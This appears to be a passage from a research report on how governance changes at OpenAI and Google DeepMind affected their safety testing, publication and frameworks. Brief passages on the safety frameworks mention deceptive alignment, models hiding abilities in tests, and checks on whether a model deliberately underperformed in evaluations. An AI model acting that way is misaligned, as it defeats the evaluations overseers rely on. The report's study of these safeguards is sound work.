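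Launching GPT-3 as a product was a much sharper break from OpenAI's stated plans. In March 2019 OpenAI had said that it was working exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. In July it added that building a product "would mean changing our focus". Less than eleven months later it launched one that let customers send text to GPT-3 over the internet and get text back, but not download the model. The service began as a free two-month trial, according to The Next Web (2020). In September OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

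OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for keeping the model on its own servers: sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work; few other organisations could afford to run such a large model; and OpenAI could cut off people who misused it, which would be impossible if anyone could download it. OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live, asking how risky and open-ended it was and who would use it.

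### Whether less openness means less safety

Between 2018 and 2020, OpenAI became less open but gained more control over misuse, so whether it became safer depends on which of these is scored as a safety practice. After November 2019 it could not stop spammers from using GPT-2, but it could deny them access to GPT-3.

The main loss from restricting access to GPT-3 was outside scrutiny. Four research institutions studied the full GPT-2 before its release, and afterwards anyone could examine the model directly. With GPT-3, OpenAI admitted a very limited number of academic researchers to a programme that had tens of thousands of applicants, and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. This made independent researchers less able to find dangers that OpenAI had missed.

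The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had already raised a related problem with GPT-2. It left open whether withholding the model was right, but objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that researchers had to consider how people might misuse their work.

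A developer may withhold a model to protect the public or to protect its sales. The two look the same at release but should differ later. A developer that withholds a model for safety should relax its restrictions as evidence grows that the model is harmless, and should readily give access to researchers who study its risks. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 fits that description fairly well. Its record on GPT-3 is mixed. Its reviews of applications served safety, but Microsoft got a licence within four months, while most academic applicants were still waiting. I think keeping GPT-3 closed was neither a gain nor a loss for safety overall.

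Safety research would be a better measure, because OpenAI predicted in its Charter that sharing it would become more important as other publishing declined. OpenAI published a long report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), after adopting the new structure. In December 2020 Altman said the company's focus on safety research had "never been stronger", but he gave no figures, and the counts by Delaney and colleagues start only in 2022.

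### The departures that led to Anthropic

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Amodei, by then its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. Nearly a dozen others left with him and his sister Daniela within weeks, according to a 2026 Wall Street Journal account by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima. They went on to found Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark had earlier written, with four others, the announcement that OpenAI would withhold GPT-2.

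Departures like these can change a company even if the people who stay behave as before. If 20 people in a company of 100 would argue for delaying a doubtful release, and ten of them leave, the cautious share of staff falls from 20% to about 11%. The company also loses people whose threats to resign could influence its decisions, as such threats did in 2017.

Whether the governance change caused these departures depends on why people left. Both sides were polite at the time. OpenAI said the leavers' new project would probably focus "less on product development and more on research", and Amodei told colleagues they all shared the goal of safe AGI. Hagey and Jin describe a memo from his last weeks at OpenAI in which he contrasted "market" companies, such as OpenAI, with "public-good" companies that would do safety research and address the dangers of AGI. His ideal was 75% public good and 25%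 market.

Amodei has since put more weight on trust. In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he said that the disagreements over safety alone were "not sufficient to leave", and that dishonesty and a sense that people's values were not what they claimed made it hard to stay. According to The Decoder, he has also complained that top leaders made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and releases.

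These later statements deserve somewhat less weight because they come from the head of a competitor that markets itself as the safer choice. Hagey and Jin also found more ordinary grievances over power and credit. Amodei had clashed with Brockman since at least 2018. When Altman asked Amodei to stay, he insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman.

The Microsoft veto is the strongest link between the departures and the governance change, because Amodei treated it as a betrayal of the Charter. Yet he stayed for another year and a half, and he had already considered quitting in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit. The new structure probably contributed to the split, but the leaders were quarreling before it existed, and those quarrels might have caused the split anyway.

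The staff's move from OpenAI to Anthropic also complicates any later comparison between the two firms. If they had made OpenAI more cautious, their departure weakened OpenAI's safety practice and strengthened Anthropic's, so the gap between the firms would be larger than OpenAI's own decline.

### What the timing suggests

Only GPT-2 and GPT-3 have a detailed public record of how OpenAI weighed the risks of release, and OpenAI had already begun releasing GPT-2 when it changed its legal form. Two cases are far too few to show a trend, so the five explanations have to be judged by the order of events.

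The change in legal form probably did not affect OpenAI's safety practice abruptly, because OpenAI completed the GPT-2 releases under the new structure and did not launch a product for another fifteen months. It may have had a slower effect, since it allowed OpenAI to bring in Microsoft as an investor, and Microsoft wanted technology to sell.

Commercial pressure fits the GPT-3 decision better, and OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons. But growing capability could also explain the decision, since GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and OpenAI had said in 2018 that it expected to publish less as the risks increased. Outside rules probably played little part, since OpenAI cited no legal requirement when it explained either release.

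The departure of Anthropic's founders cannot explain OpenAI's turn to commercial products, because they were still there when it created the capped-profit company and began selling access to GPT-3, a project Amodei had led. If their absence made OpenAI less careful, the change should appear only from 2021 onwards.

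## OpenAI from 2022 to 2025: changes in practice under one legal form

OpenAI kept its capped-profit form until October 2025. A new legal form could therefore explain earlier changes in its safety practice only if they were made in anticipation of the conversion, which OpenAI publicly proposed in December 2024.

The same legal form can still have different effects as a company grows. Employees' and investors' profit shares were worth far more in 2023 than in 2019, so the nonprofit's control came under much more pressure. Ownership and control also shifted in 2023. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Microsoft invested another $10 billion and increased its claim on OpenAI's future revenue. In November, five of the nonprofit's six directors lost or gave up their seats.

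### GPT-4 and the test in India

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Evaluators had six months to test it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. More than 50 outside experts tried to make the model misbehave, and OpenAI described the results in a system card, a report on a model's risks and the tests used to assess them. Some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025).

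Not all of those six months went on safety, since OpenAI was also using human feedback to make GPT-4 more helpful and accurate.

In late 2022, Microsoft ran a small test of an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India before the safety review was complete. A safety board set up by OpenAI and Microsoft was supposed to approve such uses first. Microsoft initially denied to the New York Times that the test had involved GPT-4, but confirmed in June 2024 that it had and that the board had approved the test only afterwards. Because Microsoft ran the test, the episode is better evidence about OpenAI's influence over its main investor than about OpenAI's own testing.

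The nonprofit's directors probably had little to do with GPT-4's long testing period. According to the Daily Journal, Helen Toner, a director at the time, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media. Directors who did not know about the launch are very unlikely to have set ChatGPT's safety tests.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to look for ways to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI also needed compute (computing power) to train new models and run ChatGPT.

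Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that six people familiar with the team's work said the team never received close to that share. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips, even though its total budget was far below 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

One of the six said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% of the July 2023 total in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. At 5% a year, the team would have been due about 4% of that total by the time OpenAI closed it in May 2024. The promised amount also did not grow with the company, so if OpenAI's computing power increased fivefold, 20% of the old total would be only 4% of the new one.

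The wording therefore makes it hard to prove OpenAI had broken the promise by May 2024. The rejected requests are stronger evidence, because OpenAI had presented the promise as a sign of how seriously it took the problem, and the team was short of compute. Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

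Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, but one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Dismissing the chief executive was the strongest power the legal structure gave the directors. Within days most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman had returned as chief executive. Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever, three of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, left the board. Sutskever had publicly regretted his vote when the staff rebelled.

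Safety was only part of the dispute. Toner testified that the directors were concerned about Altman's leadership, and not mainly about ChatGPT's safety, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. She said his relationships with investors had made the problems worse.

Some complaints about honesty did involve safety reviews. McCauley accused Altman of misleading others about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, needed an internal review before launch. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) recounts that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the directors and regretted what he called misunderstandings.

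The staff revolt showed that the legal right to dismiss the chief executive gave the board little power if employees would leave with him. Many employees had a share in the company's profits through its capped-profit structure, but they also had reasons connected with the mission for supporting Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, supported his return because she thought it was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart and ending up inside Microsoft.

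### The closing of two safety teams

Sutskever never returned to work after the crisis, but OpenAI did not announce his departure until May 2024. Leike resigned two days after that announcement, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded Superalignment and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its wider research.

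Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in reply to Leike that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They said they wanted to emphasize testing models already in development much more than theories about controlling future ones.

In late 2024 OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and the danger that a few companies would gain too much power from it. Members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue her work, and left.

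Other safety researchers had been leaving throughout the year. Kahn counted at least six besides Sutskever and Leike by May, and in August Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left, including co-founder John Schulman. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic. Like the 2020 departures, their moves make the two firms harder to compare.

It is hard to find out why people left OpenAI before mid-2024, because the company had required departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised it or even mentioned that the clause existed. Altman said he had not known about the provision, was embarrassed by it and had never enforced it. The provision still gave unhappy employees a strong reason to leave quietly.

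OpenAI still employed safety staff after closing the teams. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined the board in August 2024, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. They trained models to respond safely, tested them for dangerous abilities and investigated misuse. Kolter said that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety.

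Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI shifted its safety work from research on future systems towards protecting its current products. Product safeguards also serve commercial interests, whereas research on controlling a superintelligence has a much weaker business case. OpenAI therefore cut back the safety work most likely to depend on its mission.

### Testing falls from months to days

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o, released that May, into about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

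In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that evaluators now had only days to test OpenAI's new models, sometimes less than a week. The newspaper cited eight people, who were either OpenAI employees or outside testers. One tester called the change "reckless", and some researchers said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with making biological weapons. According to City AM, OpenAI said it still prioritised safety through automated tools and tests on nearly finished models.

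Automation could explain part of the decline in testing time. Once a laboratory has built a test for a known danger, it can run the test on the next model in hours. Six months of testing for GPT-4 in 2023 and three days for a modest update in 2025 might therefore reflect similar care. But automated tests are least useful for finding dangers nobody has thought of, and GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its dangerous capabilities.

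The published figures may also measure different things, since six months was roughly the whole period between training and release, whereas "days" was the time particular testers had. The testers, who had worked under both arrangements, described a large cut, so the direction of the change is credible, but its exact size is unknown.

### New rules and more disclosure

OpenAI also adopted stricter formal procedures. In December 2023, the month after Altman's return, it published its first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It committed the company to testing models for four kinds of danger and rating each risk low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if every risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if none was critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations to management, and the board could reverse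 management's decisions.

OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, tightening some parts and loosening others:

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that could block a release | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomous action | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI that improves itself |
| Other dangers | A commitment to look for unknown risks | A list for further study, including models that hide their abilities in tests |
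| Evidence on safeguards | Risk ratings before and after safeguards | A separate report on whether the safeguards are good enough |
| Models with additional training | Tests of specially trained versions | A narrower testing requirement |
| A rival's release of a dangerous model | No special rule | OpenAI may relax its own requirements |

The separate safeguards report was an improvement because staff had to show that protections worked. OpenAI loosened its approach when it removed persuasion from the main list, although it said it would deal with that risk through its usage policies and other rules.

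The most revealing change is the provision on rivals, which allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Seven years earlier, in its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had promised that in some circumstances it would respond to a rival's progress by ceasing to compete. The provision is also a written example of interference.

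The newsletter Obsolete reported that an OpenAI spokesperson, when asked about the reported cuts in testing, pointed to the revised framework. But a framework sets out what a company should do, and outsiders need other evidence to know whether the company does it. Insiders may struggle too, as a former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

OpenAI also published system cards inconsistently. The GPT-4o card appeared in August 2024, three months after the model's release. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had no system card of its own because OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model. Even so, OpenAI was publishing much more about its tests than it had before 2022.

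In May 2024 the board set up a Safety and Security Committee, whose first members included Altman. He left it that September, when it became an oversight committee, chaired by Kolter, with the power to delay a release. This gave part of the board a clearer role in releases than the directors had in 2022, and the committee kept a role after the 2025 conversion.

These changes contradict the claim that safety practice simply collapsed after November 2023, but they do not show that the new board caused the improvement. OpenAI had created its preparedness team before Altman's dismissal, and other leading developers were making similar promises in 2023. More capable models also gave any developer a reason to have such a policy.

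### The testimony and the verdict

Witnesses testified about many of these events at a trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the charity he had helped to fund. The testimony was under oath, but each side chose its witnesses to support its case, and Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI.

Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers called, testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products while she worked there. She had also worried that the directors who joined after November 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. She said that "it would be difficult to achieve the mission" without the work done by the two closed teams.

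OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined Campbell about the enormous amounts of computing power AI requires, such as OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported. Musk himself had told the other founders in 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to an AP analysis carried by Hürriyet Daily News.

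Campbell also said that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's. Musk had already conceded on the stand that being a for-profit AI company created a safety risk and that xAI shared it. Campbell's comparison helped OpenAI in court, but it is consistent with her claim that OpenAI had declined, because OpenAI could have become less careful and still been more careful than xAI.

McCauley, who joined the board in November 2018, said in a recorded deposition that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure because it was designed to resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on managers keeping the directors informed, and she said the board had come to doubt what Altman told it. She also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the company.

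On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

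The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's main claims were that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. Even a decision on the merits of those claims would not have established whether OpenAI's safety practice had improved or worsened.

### Did the nonprofit's control matter before November 2023?

On one reading, the nonprofit never had much practical control. The directors were not told about ChatGPT in advance, depended on Altman for information and could not prevent his return after they dismissed him. Musk's lawyer argued that the nonprofit was in charge only in name, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. If so, OpenAI's earlier caution came from its staff and managers, and replacing the board should have made little difference.

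Alternatively, the nonprofit's control may have restrained OpenAI until the old board lost its seats. GPT-4's long tests and the compute pledge came before November 2023, while the team closures and the reports of much shorter testing came afterwards. The five sources who told Kahn that the compute shortage worsened after the crisis also support this reading.

Testing fell from about six months to about a week at some point between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. The board changed during those 14 months, but ChatGPT also grew rapidly and competition to release new models was strong. Two measurements are not enough to show which of these mattered more.

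The compute shortage has another possible explanation. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only member of Superalignment with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. He lost his board seat and stopped working at OpenAI during the same crisis, so his absence could have caused the shortage regardless of who was on the board.

The first reading fits OpenAI's everyday decisions better. There is no clear public example of the old board delaying a release or forcing managers to test a model for longer. The board may still have influenced managers who feared it would intervene, and that threat became much less credible after the board's strongest sanction failed. The expected conversion could have contributed to the shorter tests of 2025, but the compute shortage, the closure of Superalignment and the hurried GPT-4o tests all came before OpenAI publicly proposed it.

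The conversion in October 2025 further weakened the nonprofit's legal control over OpenAI, but this might change little if the nonprofit had already lost most of its practical influence.

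## DeepMind under Google and the 2023 merger with Google Brain

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, they tried to protect their purpose through conditions of sale. DeepMind never had a nonprofit above it that could dismiss its managers.

### The conditions of the sale

Besides money, the founders wanted Google to promise that it would set up a board to oversee the ethics and safety of the technology, and that it would keep DeepMind's work out of military and surveillance systems. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the three founders, pushed hardest for the board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong article about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis.

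They were in a good position to ask because, as Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Facebook and Elon Musk had also wanted to buy DeepMind. He put Google's price at £400 million ($658 million), at the upper end of 2014 press estimates, and said Google later spent nearly $1 billion a year on research in London.

That money makes it harder to argue that a sale to a large company simply weakens a mission. DeepMind gave up its legal independence, but it avoided the need to raise money that pushed OpenAI towards investors and products. Smith, writing for the technology news site Sifted, said DeepMind had operated largely independently "until recently", with access to Google's hardware and freedom to pursue research of no immediate use.

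The conditions are hard to assess because Google never named the members of the original ethics board and neither side published the clause on military use. By 2021, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Such a board could raise objections, but most of its members worked for Google, the company it was supposed to restrain.

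### The talks on independence

DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to gain more independence from Google. They proposed options including a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. They reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google replied that independence made little sense after it had spent so much on DeepMind. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021.

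Mallaby gave these attempts a whole chapter, and said Hassabis "didn't like it when I wrote about that". The talks suggest that the founders did not think the 2014 conditions were enough, although managers of a subsidiary may want more independence for reasons unrelated to safety.

Alphabet owned all of DeepMind both before and after the talks ended, so their end did not change DeepMind's governance in the usual sense. DeepMind's leaders lost only the prospect of a stronger legal tie to the mission. Any effect on safety practice would have had to come through morale, departures or a belief that resisting Google had become pointless.

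### What Google combined in April 2023, and why

On 20 April 2023, Google announced that it was merging DeepMind with Google Brain, until then part of its research division. Hassabis became head of the new unit, Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became its chief scientist.

The main reason for the merger was competition. Mallaby said that DeepMind had not been very worried about OpenAI until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Hassabis then told him "this is war". The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. According to Mallaby, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided on the merger even though the two laboratories were rivals, disliked each other and were eight time zones apart. The merger let Google use both laboratories' researchers and computing power to build one set of models, named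 Gemini.

At least four things changed at the same time. DeepMind's researchers gained thousands of colleagues from Google Brain, which had a different founding purpose. The combined unit became responsible for a commercial product line that Google was building into its search engine and office software. Its staff grew to about 6,000 by 2025. It was also trying to catch up with a rival, after years when DeepMind had believed it was ahead.

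These changes could affect safety practice in opposite directions. A laboratory that launches more products has more to test but may have less time for each test. A larger staff can include more safety researchers even if they are a smaller share of the total. More safety work or hastier testing after April 2023 would therefore be weak evidence about whether the founding mission influenced safety practice.

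Google Brain is a somewhat useful comparison because it had the same owner and the same new competitor as DeepMind without sharing its founding mission. If Google Brain's practice was already changing in the same direction as DeepMind's before the merger, a weakening of DeepMind's mission cannot have caused that change.

### Practice on both sides of the merger

Only some of the practices that people cite as evidence about Google DeepMind existed in a comparable form before April 2023.

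| Practice | Before the merger | By late 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | Broad publication, including the AlphaFold 2 code | Reported delays of up to six months for some generative AI papers | Comparable; less open |
| Limits on weapons work | The 2014 sale condition and Google's 2018 pledge | Google removed its pledge in 2025 | Comparable; weaker |
| Safety teams | Technical safety and ethics teams | More alignment researchers; risk assessment team moved out | Partly comparable; mixed |
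| Safety framework | None | Four versions since May 2024 | New |
| Safety reports on commercial models | Model cards in research papers, but no mass-market chatbot | Reports on Gemini models, at least one of them late | Mostly new |

### Publishing research

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, offers the closest comparison between releases before and after the merger. In July 2021, DeepMind published the AlphaFold 2 paper in *Nature* with its code. In May 2024, *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code, and scientists could use the system only through a website with restrictions. After many scientists protested, Google DeepMind released the code in November 2024 for non-commercial use.

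Google DeepMind kept the code private partly to protect the drug-discovery business of Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that Alphabet created in 2021. That commercial interest predated the 2023 merger, so DeepMind might have withheld the code even if it had remained a separate unit.

Rules on language-model research also began to tighten before the merger. In January 2023, Hassabis told Time that DeepMind might have to publish less openly, because some competitors read its work without contributing their own. The next month, according to the Washington Post, Dean told Google's researchers that they could share papers only after the work had been turned into products. The release of ChatGPT explains the timing better than the merger does, since Dean's instruction came two months before the merger. The instruction also came from the side that did not share DeepMind's founding mission.

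In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee said the company had blocked a paper that showed Gemini to be less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4, and a second paper that exposed weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities. Google did not publish the rules, so outsiders cannot check how they worked or whether they still applied in late 2026.

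An embargo can prevent harm when a paper would help people misuse a model. Delaney and colleagues note that some safety techniques also make models more capable, which gives a company a commercial reason to keep them secret. But blocking a paper because it showed that Gemini was less safe than its rivals would deprive users of information they need.

The trend extended beyond Google. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a study of papers from five AI companies and six universities, describes company research teams working more closely with product teams and keeping more findings internal. Microsoft and Meta were among the five, so firms without DeepMind's founding mission faced similar incentives. The study's data end in March 2025 and cannot show the effect of the embargo reported the following month.

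### The safety framework

DeepMind had no safety framework before the merger, and neither did its main competitors. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, describes Google DeepMind as the third of the leading AI companies to adopt one. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists the dates of the framework's four versions.

| Version | Date | Main contents or changes |
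|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Danger thresholds for autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Procedures for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Sharper thresholds, and explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Lower warning levels and stronger recommended security |

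The framework centres on "critical capability levels", which describe abilities that could contribute to severe harm if Google took no precautions. One example is the ability to give substantial help to people with modest resources who want to build a biological weapon. Google tests how close a model is to each level. It sets an alert threshold just below the level to identify models that may reach it soon, possibly before the next scheduled assessment.

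Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that this version defines five critical levels and two tracked ones. One critical level applies if a model can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Version 3.1 also recommends stronger protection against theft by insiders and non-state groups for models that reach the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation.

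Most of these revisions made the framework more detailed or more demanding. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) added a fuller account of how it identifies risks and decides whether they are acceptable. The main weakness is enforcement. According to the outside assessment of version 3.1, the new levels and stronger security were welcome, but the governance section was thin and the framework still relied on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability. Under version 2.0, Google's adoption of the protocols might also depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its own provision on rivals two months later.

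The framework is a clear improvement on paper, but the merger doesn't explain it well. Google DeepMind published the first version 13 months after the merger, when Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs. Four days later, it joined other companies in the Seoul pledge to adopt such policies. The technology had also become more dangerous. An independent DeepMind would probably have had much the same reasons to write a framework.

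### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, until about three weeks later. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish such reports for significant new models. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model internally, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

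The card came out before general availability in June, which was consistent with Google's explanation. But the public was already using the model, and an "experimental" label does not make it less capable of harm. TechCrunch reported that the card was short and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.

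No comparable delay occurred before the merger. DeepMind included model cards in its papers on language models such as Gopher and Chinchilla, but did not offer those models to the public. It also held back Sparrow, a chatbot it described in September 2022. DeepMind was cautious in this period, but caution was easier to maintain when it had no product to launch.

Google disclosed more about its most powerful model in 2026, so the late model card of 2025 did not begin a steady decline in reporting. On 30 September, Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon to a restricted group for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, covers tests by independent outsiders, each danger in the framework, and whether the model recognised tests and deliberately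 underperformed in them.

### Military work

In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. Before the merger, DeepMind's work therefore had the protection of both the sale condition and Google's pledge.

Google removed the list of prohibited uses on 4 February 2025. In a post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, pointed to global competition over AI and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on national security. On the same day, Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its safety framework. One commitment became weaker while another became more detailed under the same owner and managers, so different parts of safety practice changed in different ways.

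Time reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the staff, had signed a letter that May asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. The letter is evidence that part of the founding generation's outlook survived the merger but did not control the company's decisions.

OpenAI had removed its own general ban on military uses in January 2024, while it was still a capped-profit company. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Government demand was rising across the industry, so the merger alone probably did not lead Google to drop its pledge. The 2014 condition had lost much of its practical effect by then, since the head of DeepMind was publicly defending the new policy.

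### Safety teams

DeepMind had technical safety researchers before the merger and set up an ethics unit in 2017. Its main team on the safety of highly advanced AI reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to that point, or about 90% in 20 months. The whole organisation had also expanded, so the figures do not show whether safety's share of staff grew.

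In 2026, a separate team of about 90 people assessed Gemini's risks. Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, lists chemical, biological and nuclear threats among these risks. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving the team in early September from DeepMind to the department responsible for public policy and lobbying.

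Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises the concern that assessors who no longer sit with the developers may learn about a model's problems later. But assessors who report to the people launching Gemini have a conflict of interest. The transfer did not reduce the number of safety staff, so its effect will depend on whether the team can still see models early and delay their release.

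### Whether an earlier date fits better

If the mission had already stopped influencing DeepMind when Google bought it in 2014, the 2023 merger could not have caused that change, and DeepMind's conduct between the two events would show how it behaved without an effective mission. There is too little evidence from before the sale to test this directly. DeepMind was free to do research without an obvious product, which could mean that the mission still mattered, but could equally mean that Google was rich and willing to wait.

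The failed talks of 2021 do not mark a clear break either. DeepMind released the AlphaFold 2 code three months after the talks ended, and was still holding back Sparrow more than a year after they ended. Suleyman, who had pushed hardest for outside oversight, had left DeepMind in 2019. If the loss of influential people mattered most, part of the effect should have appeared before 2021.

The recorded changes in safety practice match the months after ChatGPT's release more closely than they match any of the governance dates. Hassabis's warning about openness, Dean's publication rule and the decision to merge all came in those months. *Book review* quotes Mallaby's conclusion that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". In Campbell's terms, the merger was largely a cosymptom, produced by the same competitive threat that was changing safety practice. The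 merger may still have added to that change by tying DeepMind's researchers to Google's products, but no public evidence isolates its contribution.

Control over DeepMind changed more clearly in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and Gemini, reporting to Pichai. Dean left to co-found a public benefit corporation. He said that people outside a publicly traded company had more room to make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

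Google was again under commercial pressure. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and the company had lost prominent researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google was moving AI leadership from London to California to speed up Gemini's development, and that some London staff were leaving.

Hassabis, who had sought legal independence for the laboratory, no longer ran it, and its risk assessors moved to another department a month later. If the mission had depended on his authority, safety practice should weaken from this point. Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon eight weeks after the reshuffle, which is early evidence against an abrupt decline, although the model's testers had done much of their work under the old arrangement.

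## OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation in 2025 and the year after

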